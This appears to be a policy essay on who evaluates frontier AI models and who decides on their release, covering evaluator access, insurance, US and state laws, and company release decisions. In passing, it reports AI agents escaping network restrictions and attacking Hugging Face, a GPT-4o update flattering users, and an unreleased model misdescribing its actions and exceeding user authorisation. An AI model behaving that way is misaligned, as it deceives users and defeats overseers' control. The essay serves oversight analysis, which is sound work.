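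One claim Apollo will test is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If its team reads 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts and finds no attempts, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 transcripts contain one. If OpenAI's staff had produced 10 million transcripts, up to about 3,000 of them could still contain an attempt. The calculation assumes that the readers would recognise an attempt and that the sample was random, so it would not apply if the company chose the transcripts.

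Apollo Research favours assessments that begin with specific claims, so that the evaluator can say which evidence would support or refute each one. This makes it harder to present a superficial visit as an audit. However, the evaluator may miss problems that nobody thought to include in a claim, which is Von Arx's concern about narrow tasks. METR's first assessment at OpenAI is a compromise, because it covers a single training run but METR decides what to look for within it.

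Readers can judge an evaluator's conclusions better if they know what the evaluator couldn't do. SecureBio promises to publish the settings it used, how long it had with the model, and how any limits on either are likely to have affected its judgment. Apollo's reports will also list the questions it couldn't assess.

### Evaluators who want to be invited back

METR takes no fees, so a common pool would do little to protect it. But it couldn't do much of its work without the access developers give it. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

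The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how this can affect a report. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They needed six, over three visits, and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, but admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents had influenced some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction.

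They deserve credit for admitting this. But the risk of exposure does little to stop evaluators from softening their wording, because a gentler adjective always has an innocent explanation, even though someone who rechecks the work can show that an evaluator concealed a failed test.

There is also some evidence that an evaluator can criticise a developer without losing access. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic gave METR much deeper access later in the year. But Anthropic could decide differently after a more damaging review. Apollo's four-month pilot raises the same concern, because Apollo has said it wants broader access later, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. A guaranteed right of access would protect evaluators better than any funding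 arrangement, and the proposed schemes for state-licensed verifiers could provide one.

### Secrets and scarce experts

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, since an evaluator might see the secrets of several competitors. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes some of METR's precautions. METR refers to each unreleased model by an animal codename, and only the researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs. METR's team at Anthropic is also closed off from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects. These precautions reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for accessing public models and, in a separate incident, had systematically probed its infrastructure. It believes they obtained no sensitive information.

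Evaluators have secrets to protect as well, such as their test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) considers how cryptography and specialised hardware could let each side keep its secrets from the other. These tools suit running tests on a model better than interviewing its developer's staff.

According to Reuters, companies and evaluators have also discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. Staff are unlikely to speak candidly in front of a company observer. Such a ban would make each evaluator more dependent on a single developer and prevent METR from comparing practices at Anthropic and OpenAI. It would also make experts even harder to find.

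Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab. He says large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice, while six researchers with an employee's access will spend most of their time keeping up with what they receive. He still prefers the arrangement to having none. The investments by Anthropic and Accenture may eventually increase the supply of evaluators, but Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it may have an interest in finding that the models are safe.

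Redaction limits what readers can check for themselves. METR used internal data and interviews with employees to study how quickly Anthropic's research was speeding up, but Anthropic's redactions prevented it from publishing its more detailed estimates. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could also help other companies speed up, which would increase the risks that METR worries about.

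He may well be right. But readers then have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement only if METR has better reasons to be honest. The right to challenge redactions publicly helps, because a company that redacts too much risks an embarrassing dispute, but it helps less if the evaluator fears losing access.

### When a finding changes nothing

A company can still release a model after an embedded evaluator establishes that it is dangerous. None of the arrangements at Anthropic or OpenAI gives the evaluator a veto over release, and Anthropic says the safety of its models remains its own responsibility.

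In the worked example, a developer with a harm share of 0.2 gives a dangerous model a restricted release, which is worth 6 to it before its share of the harm and 2 after. If the evaluator tells only the company's leaders, nothing changes, because they already know that the model is dangerous. If she publishes her finding, customers may leave and lawsuits may become more likely. The developer will hold the model back if the publicity costs it more than 2.

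A developer with a harm share of 0.04 is harder to deter. A full release of the dangerous model is worth 6 to it, so if publicity reduced the value of any release by 3, it would still release the model without restrictions. The public would have an accurate report from the evaluator, but the dangerous model would already be on sale.

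## The view that someone else should decide on release

Some critics of self-regulation want to take the release decision away from developers. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) compares AI companies with Boeing, which wouldn't decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem was ready to fly, and with drug companies, which don't have the final say on whether their trials justify approval.

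Implementation theory supports the view that someone other than the developer should decide on release. A developer that bears 20% of the harm will still give a model a restricted release when it knows the model is dangerous, so better tests alone won't lead it to hold the model back.

An outside decision-maker still has to find out which models are dangerous. Suppose a regulator shares society's preferences. She allows full release if she believes a model is safe, holds it if she believes it is dangerous, and allows restricted release if she learns nothing. The table gives society's expected payoff, assuming the developer knows whether the model is safe.

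| Harm share λ | Developer decides | Regulator decides on the developer's word | Regulator decides with a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | −10 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.08 | 5.2 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 5.2 | 8 | 8 |

At λ = 0.2, the developer would lose 10 by fully releasing a dangerous model, so it has no reason to tell the regulator that the model is safe. At λ = 0.08, it would gain 2 from fully releasing a dangerous model and nothing from a hold, so it would call every model safe and the regulator would learn nothing. Moving the decision to the regulator without improving the evidence can therefore leave society worse off, because this developer would at least restrict the dangerous models if the decision were its own.

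### Who pays for the evidence

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, study an informer who pays for research and an evaluator who decides whether to approve the product. The informer gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad. The evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Both see the results as they arrive.

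The informer keeps testing until confidence in the product either rises to an approval standard, *S*, or falls to a level, *s*, at which further research isn't worth the money. Nobody can force the informer to continue, so it always controls *s*. Control of *S* depends on who can commit:

- Under *informer authority*, the informer can apply only once, and the evaluator must say yes or no. The informer stops testing as soon as the evaluator is barely willing to approve.
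- With *no commitment*, the evaluator can always ask for more evidence. Since she doesn't pay for it, she demands more than she needs to break even. The informer then faces a harder target and gives up sooner after bad news.
- Under *evaluator commitment*, she announces the standard before research starts. She chooses a lower one than she would otherwise insist on, because this encourages the informer to continue after bad news. Both sides gain.

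In the early twentieth century, American drug companies generally decided when to sell a drug, and doctors and patients decided whether to use it. Congress introduced formal approval in 1938, after a toxic solvent in a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 106 people, and the Food and Drug Administration gradually gained the power to demand more evidence. Amendments in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, allowed the agency to set standards in advance.

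If there is no discounting of future payoffs, Henry and Ottaviani's model implies that a developer gives up at the *s* that solves

*v* = *K*[*h*(*S*) − *h*(*s*) − (*S* − *s*)*h*′(*s*)], where *h*(*q*) = (2*q* − 1) ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))

Here *v* is the developer's gain from approval, and *K* rises with the cost of testing and the noise in the results. In the illustration below, everyone starts 80 per cent confident that a model is safe, and *v* is 5.3 times *K* when testing is cheap. The evaluator gains 10 from approving a safe model and loses 90 from approving a dangerous one, so she breaks even at 90 per cent confidence.

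| Cost of testing | Approval standard | Developer gives up at | Safe models approved | Dangerous models approved | Evaluator's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 26% | 93% | 20% | 3.9 |
| Low | 99% | 41% | 83% | 3% | 6.1 |
| Twice as high | 95% | 50% | 79% | 17% | 3.3 |
| Twice as high | 99% | 77% | 17% | 1% | 1.2 |

When testing is cheap, the evaluator does better with the stricter standard. When it costs twice as much, the developer abandons most of its safe models under the stricter standard, so the evaluator does better with the lenient one. But once a developer has reached 95 per cent, the evaluator would want more evidence, because she doesn't pay for it. A developer that expects this may give up early or never start testing, so the evaluator has to commit to being lenient beforehand.

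Henry and Ottaviani find that the costs and delays of research largely reverse the ranking of evaluator commitment and informer authority. If research were free and instant, evaluator commitment would always lead to the right decision, while informer authority would let through too many harmful products. When research is costly and slow, the evaluator ignores the informer's gains from approval and may demand too much evidence, and the informer abandons research too early. They conclude that informer authority is best for society when research is expensive enough.

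That conclusion is less favourable to AI developers than it may appear, because even under informer authority, someone who would suffer from a bad product can refuse it. A patient can decline a drug, but the victim of a cyberattack has no say in whether a developer releases the model used in the attack.

### Tests that unsafe developers would rather not take

A regulator can also design a test so that developers of unsafe models don't want to apply. Suppose applying costs *C*, approval is worth *R*, and an unsafe model passes with probability α. The developer of an unsafe model expects to gain α*R* − *C*, so it will apply whenever α is greater than *C*/*R*. If the fee is $2 million and approval is worth $1 billion, the false-pass rate must be no more than 0.2 per cent to deter these developers. If the test wrongly passed 5 per cent of unsafe models, they would expect to gain by applying even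 if the fee were $49 million.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) builds on this condition. In its scheme, a regulator offers providers a menu of licences. Each licence caps what the provider may charge, and the cap depends on how its model performs on the test. No licence lets a non-compliant provider expect to recover its entry fee, but every compliant provider can find one that makes entry profitable.

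Suppose a model must refuse more than 90 per cent of dangerous requests. The developer pays $2 million for a licence that initially lets it earn $2 million. Each refusal in the test multiplies that amount by 1.1, up to a limit of $1 billion, and each failure multiplies it by 0.1. For a model that refuses exactly 90 per cent of requests, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the developer can't expect to gain, however long the test. For a model that refuses 99 per cent, the average multiplier is 1.09, and 66 refusals in a row would raise the amount from $2 million to the limit.

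The researchers tried a licence of this kind on two models that sorted pictures of birds. In the training pictures, 95 per cent of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could do well by looking at the background. The entry fee was 15 and the licence was capped at 250. The licence of the model trained to avoid this shortcut grew to the cap, while that of the model that often relied on the background never recovered the fee.

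Singh, Rodemann and colleagues prove that such a scheme can deter every non-compliant provider and attract every compliant one only if mixing non-compliant models always produces a non-compliant result and the set of non-compliant results includes its boundary. Some natural safety rules don't meet the first condition. Suppose a model must refuse more than 95 per cent of dangerous requests in both biology and cybersecurity. One model refuses 100 per cent in biology and 92 per cent in cybersecurity, and another does the reverse. Both fail, but a service that picks one of them at random for each request refuses 96 per cent in both subjects and passes.

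A regulator can treat all such mixtures as non-compliant, but then she will also reject some models that meet the rule. She can instead set a minimum for the average of the two scores, but a strong result in biology could then hide a weak one in cybersecurity.

The scheme is a useful check on whether a test is strict enough for the money at stake. But using it to decide on frontier releases assumes that developers care only about expected profit and that the test captures the danger. A model that behaves well on every test question but helps with an attack once in a million requests would still get a favourable licence.

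### Who can stop a release

The main proposals and laws differ in who can say no, and in what happens if nobody does anything.

| Arrangement | Who can stop a release | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval, as for drugs | The agency | The model stays off the market |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | The developer can release it |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, by restricting or withdrawing a model | The developer can release it |
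| Mandatory insurance (proposed) | An insurer, by refusing cover | The model stays off the market |
| California's SB 813 | Only the developer | The developer can release it |

A bipartisan group in the US House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. The bill relies on *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses to check developers. Under an earlier draft, which DLA Piper (2026) summarised in June, the director of a federal AI standards centre would license them.

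The bill would require these verifiers to assess the largest developers on a continuing basis, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The verifiers would judge whether a developer's framework adequately reduces catastrophic risk, but the Commerce Secretary would have the power to suspend or restrict a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk, another tracker, the threshold for the largest developers is $5 billion in revenue, and violating an emergency order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million and up to ten years in prison. The fine would be small for such a company, but executives would probably take the risk of prison seriously.

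An emergency power is much weaker than a power of approval. In the worked example, an untested model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and releasing it fully would leave society worse off by 10 on average. An agency whose approval was required could wait for better evidence, but a Commerce Secretary with only an emergency power might struggle to show that catastrophe was imminent.

The European Union's AI Act also leaves the initial decision with the developer. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and can demand access to the model. If it has serious concerns about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can therefore get evidence without relying on the developer's word, but it may act only after the model has been on sale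 for some time.

### The state laws

California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026 as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, according to the official text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* also announced the signing. However, AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says that the bill failed.

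SB 813's liability shield failed. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the original bill gave developers civil immunity for harm from models that a private body had certified. Legislators rewrote the bill, as recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The final law requires a state agency to set criteria for designating verifiers by 2028, but explicitly does not require developers to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

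Dropping the liability shield probably made the law safer. Suppose certification had cut the share of harm a developer bears from 0.2 to 0.04. If the verifier had certified a dangerous model and the developer had then discovered the danger, the developer would have preferred full release to restricted release. Immunity might have persuaded more developers to seek certification, but it would have given them less reason to be cautious afterwards.

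Connecticut has kept a limited legal reward for companies that get certified. AI Frontiers reports that the state's new AI law creates a multi-year pilot in which its consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers, whose certification would help a company in court without shielding it completely. The Illinois legislature instead chose to require independent third-party audits in SB 315, according to the professional association IAPP. An audit requirement can produce better evidence, but it doesn't by itself give the auditor control over the release.

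### Insurance as a form of approval

*Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes that frontier developers buy liability insurance from private insurers, that an industry pool absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and that the federal government reinsure the most extreme losses. If a developer can't release a model without insurance, an insurer can stop the release by refusing coverage. More often, the insurer would influence the decision through the premium.

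In the worked example, an insurer that knew a model was dangerous would have to charge 100 to cover a full release and 20 to cover a restricted one. The developer earns only 10 from a full release and 6 from a restricted one, so it would hold the model back, as society wants. An insurer that couldn't tell safe models from dangerous ones would charge 20 for any full release and 4 for any restricted one. The developer would then restrict every model, as a regulator with no information would. Insurance therefore corrects the developer's incentives but doesn't provide the missing evidence about which models are safe.

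Insurers do have a reason to look for that evidence, since they lose their own money if they misjudge a risk. A LawAI post by someone who works for an AI insurance firm compares AI insurers to a fire insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood. A homeowner ignores the benefit to her neighbours when she fireproofs her house, but the insurer gains from every fire that doesn't spread.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* is less optimistic about what insurers can find out. They often can't see which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers lacked the means of verification they needed to reduce risk rather than just price it.

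Federal reinsurance could also weaken the incentive that insurance is meant to create. Suppose a disaster would cost 10,000 and the government covers everything above 1,000 for free. The premium would then reflect only a tenth of the harm, and the developer would give a dangerous model a restricted release. To avoid this, the government would have to charge for its share of the risk, so it would have to estimate the risk too.

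### Verifiers that compete for customers

Supporters of private verifiers argue that these verifiers can keep up with AI better than officials can. AI Frontiers traces the idea to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who proposed "regulatory markets" in which the government sets safety goals and licenses private regulators to meet them. Competition would encourage these regulators to find better and cheaper methods. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea, describes verification as a crash test of the product rather than a check on whether the company kept its word.

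But developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, so verifiers could also compete by being lenient. SB 813 allows a verifier to accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. A verifier therefore couldn't receive a bonus for passing a company, but it could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

Licensing lets the government punish a lenient verifier by revoking its licence. Under the condition for evaluators in the last section, if one finding puts $5 million of a verifier's business at stake and losing its licence would mean losing $50 million in future work, a chance of exposure above 10 per cent is enough to keep it honest. A verifier with one large customer has much less to lose, because its licence may be worth little more than that customer's business. IAPP reports that the June draft of the federal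 proposal also gave verifiers a liability shield, which would reduce the penalty further.

AI Frontiers prefers mandatory insurance because an insurer that is too lenient with a dangerous model has to pay for the damage. But a developer could shop around for the insurer most optimistic about its model. An insurer can also profit for years from premiums too low to cover a rare disaster, and it can't pay out more than it owns.

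### What regulators don't know and what delay costs

Developers usually know their models better than any agency does. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) makes this point in favour of liability, which lets companies choose their own safety measures, and says they are often best placed to find cheap and effective ones.

A regulator therefore has to be quite accurate to improve on a well-informed developer. When λ = 0.2, the developer's own decisions give society 5.2. A regulator that wrongly approved 10 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly rejected 10 per cent of safe ones would give society 5.4, but one with both error rates at 15 per cent would give only 4.1. When λ = 0.04, the developer's own decisions give society −10, so even the less accurate regulator would be a huge improvement.

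Delay also reduces the benefit. A regulator with a perfect test would raise society's payoff from 5.2 to 8 at λ = 0.2. If the wait reduced the value of safe releases by more than 35 per cent, that gain would disappear. This is a concern when a newer model may replace an old one within months. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry have objected to the federal draft's auditing and data-sharing requirements. An agency could limit the delay by fixing its standard in advance and setting itself a deadline.

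### How a weak rule can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that a safety requirement can make the final product less safe. In their model, a general developer first makes its technology somewhat safe. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and may make it safer. They share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety. Each pays for its own contribution, and the cost rises with the square of that contribution.

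Suppose a general developer and a specialist split a product's revenue equally, and the revenue equals the product's final level of safety. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25, so the product reaches 0.50 and each earns about 0.19. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49. If the general developer contributes nothing, the specialist will still do just enough to comply, because it earns slightly more that way than by leaving the market. The general developer's payoff rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls to 0.005, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

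With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety. A rule that binds both companies can avoid this. If the general developer must reach 0.50 and the specialist must bring the product up to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. Without the rule, both companies would have liked to promise this much, but the specialist would have cut its contribution once the general developer had reached 0.50.

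In Laufer and colleagues' model, a safety minimum can backfire even when the regulator measures safety and enforces the minimum perfectly. Their result is a strong argument against regulating only the businesses that build on frontier models, but a weak one against the FRONTIER Act or SB 315, which put duties on the frontier developers themselves. A weak rule for frontier developers could still do harm in ways the model doesn't cover, for instance if customers took a licence as proof of safety and stopped asking questions.

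### What the outside decider wants

An outside decider has preferences too, and its own optimum may differ from society's as much as the developer's does.

Officials may be too cautious because the public blames them when a product they approved causes a disaster, but rarely when they delay a useful one. If an official feels the whole loss of 90 from a dangerous release but only a tenth of the gain of 10 from a safe one, she will require almost 99 per cent confidence before approving a full release, although society would prefer full release to a hold at anything above 90 per cent. In the illustration of Henry and Ottaviani's model, only 17 per cent of safe AI models passed a 99 per cent standard when testing was expensive.

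National rivalry can bias officials in the opposite direction. A government may want its own companies to stay ahead of foreign ones, or may want to use a model's dangerous abilities itself. In the worked example, restricted release of a dangerous model leaves society worse off by 14. A government that put the strategic value of having the model on the market above 14 would allow the release, even with perfect information about the danger. It might also give little weight to harm to other countries.

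The FRONTIER Act would give the emergency power to the Commerce Secretary, whose department also promotes American business. The Secretary could still act on a catastrophic risk, but this conflicting role is a reason to want another authority that could act. BillTrack50 reports that the bill would override state laws that impose new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reports, which would leave less room for such an authority.

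## Do developers hold back models when their own tests tell them to?

The case for taking release decisions away from developers depends on how they make those decisions now. If they reliably hold back models that do badly on their own tests, an outside authority would add delays and mistakes without preventing much harm. But if they release such models anyway, better tests won't help until someone else can stop a release.

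People who trust disclosure and market pressure expect developers to hold back dangerous models out of self-interest. Supporters of published commitments expect them to do so where a framework sets a clear threshold. Supporters of embedded evaluators doubt that outsiders can tell whether developers hold models back. Supporters of an outside decision-maker expect developers to release dangerous models anyway once a launch is valuable enough.

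### Releases despite warnings or thin testing

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update to ChatGPT users that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) frankly explains how this happened.

The update did well in automated tests of its behaviour and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each model at length before launch, said that it felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. After weighing the testers' unease against the favourable data, OpenAI launched the update because users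 had reacted well. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April and later described the launch as "the wrong call". The review doesn't name the person who decided to launch.

OpenAI trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably made the model more agreeable. It then judged the update partly by whether users liked it. More data of this kind would not have helped, because people who enjoy flattery will reward it both in training and in testing. Pleasing users also helps a company keep them, so the evidence that persuaded OpenAI to launch was also evidence that the update would be good for business.

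Willison (2025), an independent software developer, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust its measurements over its testers' concerns. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* likewise treats the testers' unease as a sign that OpenAI released the update too early. Both rely heavily on OpenAI's account, so they don't independently confirm what happened inside the company.

In OpenAI's defence, testers' vague unease is weak evidence that an update is harmful. Suppose one update in ten is harmful, and testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of harmful updates and 20 per cent of harmless ones. Their unease raises the chance of harm from 10 to 25 per cent. That would justify spending another week on the update, but not abandoning it.

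OpenAI did not override a failed safety test in this case. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company used its tests for invented facts and deception mainly to track progress. It has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence is its testers' judgement.

The 2025 reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews are harder to assess, because they concern the time allowed for testing rather than a particular bad result. A report about the original launch of GPT-4o in 2024 was more specific. The Arabic technology site البوابة التقنية wrote in *تقرير* (2024) that the *Washington Post* had quoted an employee who said the company planned the launch before it knew whether the model was safe. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had neglected safety, but another representative acknowledged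 that it had compressed the safety review into one week.

A company that rushes its tests may never get the bad result that would force it to choose between safety and sales. The reports of short reviews at OpenAI therefore make the absence of warnings less reassuring, though they don't show that the company ignored a warning.

Google faced a dispute in February 2026 about which model its tests had covered. On 12 February it released an update to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

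In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked Google whether it had published any evaluations of Deep Think. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, Google said it had also run further evaluations, which showed that Deep Think was safe to release. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, and Google published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model, and that people had been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

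She is a critic of the company, and the timing doesn't prove her inference. A model can score much higher just because its developer gives it longer to think. But Google's promise also covers a material increase in performance, and the score had more than doubled. Google may well have run all the tests it should have, but outsiders can't check from its replies whether it ran them before the launch or what the results were.

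xAI's case is simpler. In August 2025 the company published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model called Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said that the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding. But a coding agent also reports on its own work, and Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control may be greater with agents than with chatbots. If xAI wanted to exempt coding models, it could have written that into the framework a week earlier.

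Of these releases, only xAI's model had failed a numerical limit that its developer had published. In the other cases, the developer had no test for the problem, may have tested too briefly, or claimed an older test was good enough. This suggests that commercial interests are more likely to affect what a company tests and how it interprets its rules than to make it openly ignore a bad result.

### Decisions to hold back

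OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best example so far of a framework working as its supporters hope. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded from tests in the first days of August and expert opinion that it could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day, 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company also said it would expand its testing, slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and pause internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's framework required it to slow down, and it did so before it was certain that Astra had crossed the threshold.

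On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance.

OpenAI held Astra back only in part, by limiting access to its most powerful cyber tools. It also warned customers that its safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, users might have to review a flagged action. For businesses that connect Astra to their own software, the task would stop, even if it had nothing to do with cybersecurity. This is a commercial cost, since customers don't want to pay for an agent that may stop partway through an overnight job.

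OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October, but shelved it in late September. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two unnamed safety evaluations. The model didn't always describe its own actions accurately, and it went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them first, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

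The model had improved in other ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that it is hard to make an agent persistent enough to get past obstacles while keeping it within its limits. OpenAI therefore held back a model that was better at the work customers pay for, a day before its annual developer conference. Under its framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on release. The company is still refining the underlying model and has since published a system card for a later one, GPT-6.2, so the decision may only have delayed a product.

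OpenAI has also paused training. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, for the latest models it intended to release (Gonzales, 2026, *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*). OpenAI said it needed time for its monitoring and security to catch up with its models. In September, after an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and other work in which its most capable models used tools.

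Other developers have reported similar decisions. In August, Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks, and Eadicicco reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. In September, ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said his company delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He also implied that the industry didn't need to slow down.

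These decisions show that developers will sometimes accept a delay. But nearly all the details come from the companies' own posts, interviews and briefings. The training pauses were also mainly a response to weak security around the models, so they provide little evidence of what a company would do with a finished model that had failed a test.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A developer can refuse to release a dangerous model and still do harm while testing it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused OpenAI of this when he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026), his office alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. The office calls the July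 attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", and Bonta blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the suit's two legal claims. California alleges that OpenAI broke the state's law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that the company's testing created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

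The complaint says OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these cases are confirmed attacks. The number is higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and higher than outside researchers had found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). California also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

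OpenAI disputes that it is careless. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California's lawsuit appeared to single OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and its work with the attorney general's office, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* reported. Anthropic and Meta have also found that their own systems broke into places they shouldn't have. This makes it less likely that OpenAI is unusually careless, but it doesn't settle whether its testing was safe enough.

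After the July attack, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS. The case may reveal whether those researchers had told leadership so before the attack. If they had, leadership accepted a known risk.

In a separate suit that concerns release decisions more directly, the Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI and Sam Altman put speed to market ahead of users' safety and ignored repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company.

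California asks for penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation and penalised both OpenAI defendants, the total would be $400,000, which would hardly affect a launch decision. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. That could cost far more and raise the share of harm that the company expects to bear.

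### When holding back is a sign of good faith

Holding back a model is good evidence that a developer is careful only if a careless developer would lose too much by doing the same. In the worked example, a careful developer has a harm share of 0.4, a careless one has a harm share of 0.04, and each has a dangerous model. The careful developer would hold its model back even if nobody were watching. The careless one would give up a gain of 6 if it held its model back instead of releasing it fully.

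Now suppose visible restraint earns a reward, such as friendlier regulators or more trusting customers. If the reward is worth more than 6, the careless developer also holds its model back, and outsiders can't tell the two companies apart. A much smaller reward would be enough for it to imitate milder forms of restraint.

| What the developer does with a dangerous model | Cost to a careless developer |
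|---|---|
| Holds it back, with nothing else to sell | 6 |
| Holds it back and keeps selling an older, safe model worth 5 | 1 |
| Releases it with restrictions | 0.8 |
| Delays full release by two weeks, when the model would sell for 40 | 0.3 |

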